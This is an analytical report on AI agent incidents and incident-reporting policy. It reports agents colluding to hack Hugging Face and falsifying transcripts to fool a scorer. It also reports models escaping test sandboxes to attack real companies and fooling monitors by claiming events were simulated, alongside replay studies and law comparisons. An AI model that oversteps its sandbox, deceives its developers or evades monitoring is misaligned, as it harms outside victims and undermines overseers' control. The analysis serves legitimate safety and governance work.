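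A chart of all unauthorised messages would therefore have reassured people in June, while a chart of only the serious ones would have alarmed them. The total number of blood clots was similarly reassuring in the first weeks of the AstraZeneca reports. OpenAI chose its categories after it knew the outcome, and it is hard to know whether anyone would have separated serious messages from the rest beforehand. It also plots the rates over training rather than by date, so it isn't clear how many days of warning a rise would have given.

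A cruder count might have worked in July. The agents' new message board began on the afternoon of July 8, and within a few hours of its main channel starting, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on July 11, about 60 hours after the board began. An alarm for agents writing an unusual number of entries to a server meant for downloads would probably have gone off two days before the extraction.

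OpenAI similarly says that its new monitoring system, in which AI reads the agents' reasoning and actions as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because some agents were not subtle; one wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the board. But OpenAI improved its ability to detect this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so the system's performance on that incident is a poor guide to how it would do on a new one.

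In effect, OpenAI already had a crude alarm. The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on July 4, and the resulting alert got a much stronger response than the June alert, whose investigators had understood more about what the agents were doing. The heavy traffic got people's attention but did not show that the agents were cooperating, and people fixed the server without dealing with the cause.

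An in-depth investigation that started on June 27 could have supplied that explanation, though perhaps not in time. The outside investigators took 18 days from the start of their first visit to the end of their last. On that schedule, the inquiry would have finished on July 15, four days after the attack started. But investigators would have had less material to read, and they would have found the cheating in the agents' messages early on. Pausing the test while they investigated would have helped more.

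Counting the 700 attackers separately would add little, since they had read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model. Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had three signals in six weeks. Whether these would have stood out depends on how many security alerts OpenAI's hacking tests normally cause.

The week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR proposed combining the two approaches. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Choosing which ones to investigate would be hard, as the June episode shows. Nobody had been harmed, the affected server was internal, and the agents were hacking in a hacking test, so staff who ranked incidents by damage would have put this one near the bottom.

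The incident drew attention once it had a victim. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that by late August, OpenAI had slowed its frontier development, and more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, had signed an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. It is hard to think of a yearly incident total that has had a comparable effect, though much of the alarm came from the hack itself, which was public weeks before the detailed reports.

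OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its new monitoring system is a false alarm. If that rule had applied to all security alerts in June, the run would have stopped, because the responders had already confirmed that the alert was real.

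## Searching developers' own logs for incidents

AI developers store records of a great many agent runs, most of which no customer or reporter will see. A developer that searches them can find failures nobody noticed and work out how rare they are. Before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a list of incidents drawn partly from such records. Anthropic searched its own records in response to the attack.

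### METR's 44 incidents

METR released its Frontier Risk Report on May 19, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given its researchers access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The report lists incidents in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The online version of the list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) grades each incident on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the top tier, the agent resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to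 shut it down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier, although seven of the incidents came from its own system card, the safety document published with the model.

METR also marks incidents that came close to what an agent would need for a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. These grades are roughly comparable to the NRC's precursor scores, which measure how close a nuclear plant came to core damage. But METR's grades are judgements rather than probabilities, so nobody can add them up to estimate total risk.

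| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

The total of 44 is not a rate, and it omits some of what METR saw. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but listed only the 18 that looked most interesting after a quick review. For the rest of the 44, it relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much detail its system cards contain. A company that published nothing would have no public incidents, much as the US Army had no near-miss reports from the Potomac. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

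### What the list showed before July

METR's report did contain a useful warning. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Its examples of overreach included using exploits to reach the internet. Less than eight weeks later, agents in OpenAI's hacking test also used exploits to reach the internet, and most of their discussion concerned tasks that no model had ever solved. Readers of METR's report could have foreseen in May that a hacking test full of such tasks was risky. METR reached its conclusion by reading individual cases, and the total count added nothing to it.

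However, its two scales grade the behaviour of a single agent and don't measure cooperation, but about 700 agents took part in what Wijk and colleagues describe as a coordinated, multi-day hack. METR later called for investigations of such incidents that would establish whether copies of a model had colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

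METR was also more confident about monitoring than the events in July justified. It reasoned that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if companies applied it, because none of the agents on its list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from a transcript. In July, at least 96 of OpenAI's transcripts contained false entries. OpenAI's monitoring did produce an alert two weeks before the attack, but its staff let the run continue.

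METR had also tested monitoring directly. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, acted as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks a current model would find this very hard, because a model has to plan in writing, and monitors that read the researcher's own notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

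### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its hacking tests for runs in which one of its Claude models had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

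In each test, Anthropic asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string, and told the model it had no internet access. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The table includes a fourth incident that Anthropic found later.

| Model | What it did | Runs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
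| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and copied its users' data | 4 | July 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | 1 | July 24 |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | 1 | July 24 |
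| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | 1 | August |

The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months. One day of searching was enough to find it, but nobody had thought to look until another company's models caused a scandal. The victims would not have raised the alarm, since neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

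Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, partly by luck. The company had agreed to let METR investigate, and while assembling transcripts, Anthropic's staff discovered a set that the first search had missed. The agreement gives METR at least eight weeks and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it allows employees to share confidential information. By comparison, OpenAI's outside investigators had six days on site and seven questions.

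Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read. Anthropic reported on September 9 that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Searches that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had written that everything around it was simulated. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged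 about 50%.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses changes the company made after the incidents. By the end of August, for example, Anthropic had added monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

### Milder incidents in October

The September search was for incidents at least as severe as the first four. A month later came Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers milder behaviour of four kinds:

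- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considers these much less severe than the break-ins and found they had little real-world effect. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The company withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it limits what other organisations can learn from each case.

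One incident from the summer became public the same week. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Officers then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

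These disclosures are hard to compare with other companies'. Fortune mentions that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, but a count of six reports can't be compared directly with a count of four categories.

### How much three incidents can tell

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% range for the true rate goes from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000, a 14-fold difference. At the lower rate, Anthropic would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more incidents, and at the higher rate a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer.

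If Anthropic counts the six runs involved instead of the three incidents, the estimate doubles to one in 23,500. The same formula then gives a narrower range, from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, but the extra precision is false because the four Opus 4.7 runs are more like one observation than four. They used copies of one model, with the same instructions, in the same environment, and they all went wrong because the testing company had given its fictional target the name of a real one.

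Even the separate incidents are not fully independent, because all of them happened in environments from one supplier, which had left the internet connected. The four incidents may amount to a single failure in how well companies isolate their tests, but they still provide four cases, involving four models, of how models behave once they get out.

The choice of which runs to divide by matters even more. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first estimate, even though nothing became safer in between. About 98% of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had hardly any opportunity to attack anyone in them.

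The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a far higher rate. In its hacking test of Mythos 5, which deliberately allowed internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. A developer can still act on this result because it shows how often the model does this when it has the opportunity, whereas the figure of one in 47,000 combines runs in which a break-in was easy with runs in which it was nearly impossible.

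Rare incidents are also easy to miss in testing. An incident that occurs once in 47,000 runs has about a 2% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 runs.

### When a rise is more than chance

Suppose developers report four serious incidents one year and eight the next. If the danger had not changed, each of the 12 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance of at least eight falling in the second year would be 19%. A doubling on this scale is therefore weak evidence that the danger has changed.

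| First year | Second year | Chance of a rise at least this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 8 incidents | 19% |
| 10 incidents | 20 incidents | 4.9% |
| 10 incidents, five from each of 2 flaws | 20 incidents, five from each of 4 flaws | 34% |
| 1 incident | 10 incidents | 0.6% |

The second row just passes the usual 5% threshold. The third row has the same totals, but each flaw in a model produces five incidents, so the analyst effectively has two events followed by four. That leaves almost no evidence of an increase.

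An analyst needs about 54 independent incidents, 18 before the change and 36 after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling at that threshold. If incidents rose from four a year to eight, collecting that many would take four and a half years on each side of the change, far longer than a leading model stays in service.

The last row supports a fair argument for counting, since small numbers can reveal a large jump and the danger from AI agents might well grow tenfold in a year. But the arithmetic holds only if people searched equally hard in both years, and in 2026 they didn't. Anthropic's first three incidents all came to light on a single day.

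When incidents are rare, waiting for a pattern also delays the warning. Evans and colleagues' rule for drug reports requires at least three cases before analysts treat a result as a signal. If incidents arrive at a steady average rate, the third takes on average three times as long to arrive as the first, which at three a year means a year instead of four months. Drug regulators accept the delay because they receive far too many reports to follow up every pair of drug and side effect. If a handful of companies produce three or four serious incidents a year, a regulator has time to investigate each one when it arrives.

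### Running one incident again

An AI agent's run is stored largely as text, so its developer can load the transcript up to a chosen action and let the same model continue from there. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations differ, and running a hundred of them lets the developer estimate how often the incident would recur, even though it happened only once. Staff can also edit the transcript first to see whether a particular piece of evidence would have changed the outcome. When a replay lasts several steps, another model imitates the systems the agent tries to use.

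Anthropic did this with three of its four incidents.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Replays in which the model stopped or held back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Nothing | 5.5% |
| | Made the real company look fictitious | 0% |
| | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 31% |
| | Added a record showing that the target was a real, years-old business | 33% |
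| | Added a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 77% |
| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 0% |
| | Added a reminder of the permitted targets three turns earlier | 40% |
| | Added the same reminder immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |

The result in the first row overturned one of Anthropic's early conclusions. In July, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had stopped an attack unprompted after recognising that the target was a real company, and gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

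How worrying that is depends on whether the model would eventually stop, which the replays didn't settle. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the Mythos 5 incidents. In July it had judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been attacking what their reasoning described as a simulation. To check this, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time, the responses the model had received from outside systems. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% of the evidence that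 way during the incident. Anthropic now attributes the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness, and thinks it should not have relied on the model's own account. An incident database that copied the cause given in July would have recorded the wrong one.

The replays also suggest remedies. Evidence that a target was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, but a clear notice that it had no permission usually did. Mythos 5 responded well to a reminder but increasingly disregarded it as it did more work, so a single instruction at the start of a 30-hour run would probably do little.

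Anthropic got better results by telling the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. The option to quit matters because, in the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was broken. It tried to quit seven more times during the run in which it broke into somebody else's machine.

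### Where the 82% comes from

In Anthropic's September report, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of 150 runs. The runs used a new simulation of the original incident rather than a replay, and an automated auditor steered the situation and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Anthropic also tested other models in the same scenario and in a second one, where they could finish a task only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

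| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempted escape in the sandbox scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A table like this lets an AI developer compare models on a small scale, much as drug regulators can compare one medicine with thousands of others. In the hacking scenario, Mythos 5's rate is more than twice that of any other model. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate in the sandbox scenario, where Mythos 5 doesn't stand out, although Anthropic's caption describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape. The rates depend heavily on the scenario, so neither column measures how dangerous a model is in general.

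Anthropic cautions that the absolute rates are probably too high because of the auditor. A deeper difficulty is that the model is right when it concludes that a simulation is fake, whereas the original incident was alarming because the model reached that conclusion when it was wrong. In every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had expressed a belief that something about the situation wasn't real. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it thought the people it dealt with were bots or actors. A high rate might therefore mean that Mythos 5 is reckless, or that it is good at recognising a test.

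Nor can any number of replays establish how often a model will get into such a situation. The rate that matters to the public is a product:

rate of incidents = (chance that the situation arises) × (chance that the model does harm once it arises)

Replays estimate only how often the model does harm once the situation arises. If the situation arose once in 100,000 runs and the model did harm in 82% of those runs, there would be one incident in about 122,000 runs. Estimating how often the situation arises requires searching the logs of ordinary use, and Anthropic doesn't know how common such conditions are there.

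Some conditions are very hard to recreate. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy exploits and a message board of notes supposedly left by other agents. None of the eight models in the table attacked. This result is only mildly reassuring, because in the real attack hundreds of agents wrote to each other for days, and a board of prepared notes is a poor substitute for that.

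Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encourage reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). That version attacked in 38% of runs. Comparing it with the ordinary Opus 4.8 gives better evidence than either figure alone, because both faced the same scenario. The result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded its agents for cheating.

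### Signs during training

Replays need an incident to start from, and Anthropic had received no warning about Mythos 5 from its tests before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed evidence about whether it was real. After the incident, Anthropic searched the model's training records for earlier signs.

The search found that in certain training tasks with mock websites, Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly or dishonestly and justified it by saying the website was simulated. In one task, it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was "a sandbox anyway". This happened in about 0.65% of such episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training, compared with 0.07% to 0.09% late in training for three earlier models. Anthropic had not been tracking this kind of reasoning closely before the incident, so the comparison was not available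 when it might have helped.

The rate would have been an unreliable warning in any case. Late in training, it was 0.21% for Opus 5, higher than for Mythos 5, yet Opus 5 did severe harm far less often in the simulated hacking scenario. The rate for Mythos 5 also fell during training, which would probably have reassured anyone watching it.

Another sign came when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one with a few exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests at the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

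## What reporting laws let regulators do with an incident

Outsiders know about Anthropic's mistake with Mythos 5 only because the company searched its own records and chose to publish what it found. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents. How much a regulator can learn from a report depends on what the report must contain and whether the regulator can demand more.

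### Which incidents developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first, and New York and Illinois adopted its definition of a critical safety incident. Any of four events qualifies:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
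- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a near miss only if the model deceived them. If a model breaks into another company's database without deceiving its developer, the developer doesn't have to report it unless somebody gets hurt or the damage is enormous.

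The report is brief, giving the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. California gives developers 15 days to file it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three laws require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Every frontier developer must report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for not reporting.

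The EU's definition sets a lower bar for harm but excludes near misses. Under the definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report these incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report under the Code includes the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, and a final version is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

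| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| First report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Near misses | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | No |
| Internal testing | Yes, if serious enough | Same as California | Same as California | Disputed |
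| Causal analysis | No | No, but the regulator could add one by rule | No | Yes, under the Code |
| Evidence of the incident to keep | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Incident records, for five years under the Code |
| Power to look further | None beyond reviewing reports | Can require more information by rule | Yearly outside audit of the company's safety framework | Commission can demand information and access to the model |

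LaRoche points out a gap in the state laws' rules on evidence. The laws require developers who publish a redacted safety document to keep the full text for five years, but do not stop them from deleting the transcripts of an incident.

The EU has a stricter rule on evidence, but it covers other products. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must investigate a serious incident. It must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) treats this duty as separate from the one on general-purpose models.

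### Which approach each law favours

California's law leads to a count of incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report, but the law doesn't authorize it to demand transcripts, question staff or order an inquiry. Starting January 1, 2027, it must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it reviewed. It may also pass individual reports to state and federal agencies, so some officials could see more than the public does.

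New York must produce similar summaries from 2028, and Illinois by 2029. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, has more freedom because it can write rules that require further information after an incident. It could therefore demand a causal analysis without new legislation. The governor signed this version of the act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

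Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its published safety framework, which must cover its response to critical safety incidents. An auditor could discover that on-call staff routinely let suspicious runs continue, but has no duty to reconstruct any particular run.

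The EU's Code favours in-depth investigation, but the developer investigates itself. The Commission can check the result because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it gained powers on August 2, 2026 to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. That was three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a yearly summary can contain

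Suppose California receives two reports in one year and four in the next, from five developers. The second year's summary might state that four critical safety incidents occurred, all involving deception of the developer and three during internal use. A reader could not tell whether the four shared a cause or whether one model was responsible for them all. Anthropic's incidents at outside organisations all began in environments from a single supplier, and a summary like this would have to omit that detail if it identified the company.

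Anonymity is difficult with so few developers. A developer that filed nothing would know that the reports came from its four rivals, and journalists who follow the industry could often guess which one. The act also bars the office from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The office will therefore have good reasons to leave out the model, the month and the method, which are the details another developer would need.

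People could learn little from the trend. Even if the danger had not changed, there would be a 34% chance that at least four of the six incidents fell in the second year. The totals also depend on when the office finishes its reviews, because each summary covers the incidents reviewed since the last one. Adding up the three states' figures could count one incident three times, because a developer that operates in all three would report it to each. Nobody outside government could match the anonymous entries to remove the duplicates.

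A summary could still show that a kind of incident has happened at all. If the first summary mentions even one case of a model subverting its developer's monitoring, that would matter more than any later rise from two cases to four. But the summary could appear a year after the incident, when customers may have moved on to another model.

### How the laws handled the July 2026 break-in

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

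The deception category comes closer to applying. The outside investigators found that some agents had put false entries in their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception doesn't clearly apply, since the test measured hacking. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first. The investigators could find the false entries only because OpenAI had let them read the transcripts. Whether an incident meets California's threshold can therefore depend on facts that emerge only from an investigation, and the law does not require one.

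OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, though *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it may not have had to, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI also reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that filing and said incident reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Act requires reports without undue delay.

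GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another. So nobody was required to let outsiders study the most closely studied failure in frontier AI.

Even with a lower reporting threshold, the laws would probably have given an earlier warning only if the deadline was short. If California had required developers to report near misses like the one behind OpenAI's June 27 alert, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, a day after the attack began. Under the same requirement, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, 11 days before the attack. A regulator would also have needed the power to ask for the transcripts and someone able to read them.

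An employee could have gone to the authorities instead, but legal protection for doing so is narrow. California and Illinois protect staff who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents and who report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the state's act. An on-call engineer worried about an odd message board could not be sure of qualifying. New York's act has no such protection, though general employment law may help.

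### What the proposals would add

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to establish whose AI agent was responsible
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
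- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would have made the July incident reportable. Better attribution would also have helped, since OpenAI identified its own agents only four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. As for sharing lessons, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already parties to an industry agreement on threats and vulnerabilities in 2025, but found it unclear how the agreement was used. Anthropic began searching its logs only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

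Requiring reports of all near misses could overwhelm a regulator. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and few of them would merit an official's time. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, advises California to think carefully about how it triages incident information and to ensure that it gets enough information on serious cases. The June alert showed that ranking incidents by damage would be a mistake.

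Guidance that the US government issued in October 2026 is a better starting point. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation.

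These define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server in late June was a control incident before any of them reached Hugging Face.

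The federal practices also cover the investigation after an incident. Developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root causes and strengthen the controls before they resume. But the practices are voluntary, and developers do the analysis themselves.

An outside investigation needs more than logs. METR's list of questions for such inquiries includes three that OpenAI left out of scope. Investigators need transcripts from before and after the incident to find out whether it was part of a wider pattern. They need to rerun the same model to learn whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also need the training records to explain how training produced the behaviour. The July investigators could not rerun the main model, so a rule on preserving evidence should cover the model as well as the files it left behind.

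### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an investigation board for computer failures. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members were federal officials and security experts from private companies. Like the NTSB, it could not regulate or punish anyone, but it also lacked the NTSB's power to subpoena documents or witnesses.

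The board completed three reviews in three years. They covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, a group of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The third review took nearly eight months, from August 2023 to April 2024. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

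The board's review also exposed an error that Microsoft had left uncorrected. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial signing key. Microsoft told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but amended it only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. This suggests that persistent outside questions can be useful even when the company cooperates.

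The board wrote a harsh report without subpoenas, which supports the case for a voluntary approach. But Microsoft had strong reasons to help, because the US government was both a victim and a major customer. A developer whose agents broke into a small foreign company would have less to lose by refusing.

The board was also easy to abolish because it rested on an executive order. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusions into US telephone companies, and no report followed. A board for AI would be more secure if Congress established it by law, as it did the NTSB, and gave it subpoena power.

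### Reporting beyond frontier developers

None of the state laws would cover the wholesaler whose agent deleted 40,000 customer records, since nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so if the agent ran on a small model, its developer wouldn't count as a frontier developer either. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold of this kind cannot account for the risks of agents. They would judge risk by how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it has. They note that about half of downloaded agents are designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

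They also want reports from every company in the chain, from the firm that trains a model to the one that deploys it. When people run a freely available model on their own computers, its developer has no logs to search, and only the operator can know what happened. Counting should work best in these conditions, because operators are numerous and fairly independent, as doctors are when they report side effects.

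Several groups have proposed such a database. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub modeled on NASA's handling of pilots' reports for the FAA. The hub would probably sit at NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce them. Its form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, and contributors who let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get better access to everyone else's. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public and journalists. Members of the public notice things that monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

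Other proposals combine the two approaches. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted the UK government to use reports both to spot early warnings and to start investigations into root causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and includes near misses in its definition of an incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting mandatory and borrows from nuclear power and aviation, but it covers models only after deployment, so it would have missed a break-in that happened during a test, as would most of the databases.

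A larger database would not fix the shortage of comparable reports. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. Without standards, more reports could produce the same mixture of duplicates and lawsuits that distorts the news-based databases.

### Objections and replies

Critics of new reporting duties worry about the cost. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The higher figure is about a third of what a mandatory federal programme for reporting cyberattacks received in 2024. Investigations cost more per case, but there would be few of them. The outside inquiry into the July attack needed only three people and about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. Even ten longer inquiries a year would need a much smaller staff than the NTSB's 416. New York and Illinois charge large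 developers for the cost of running their laws.

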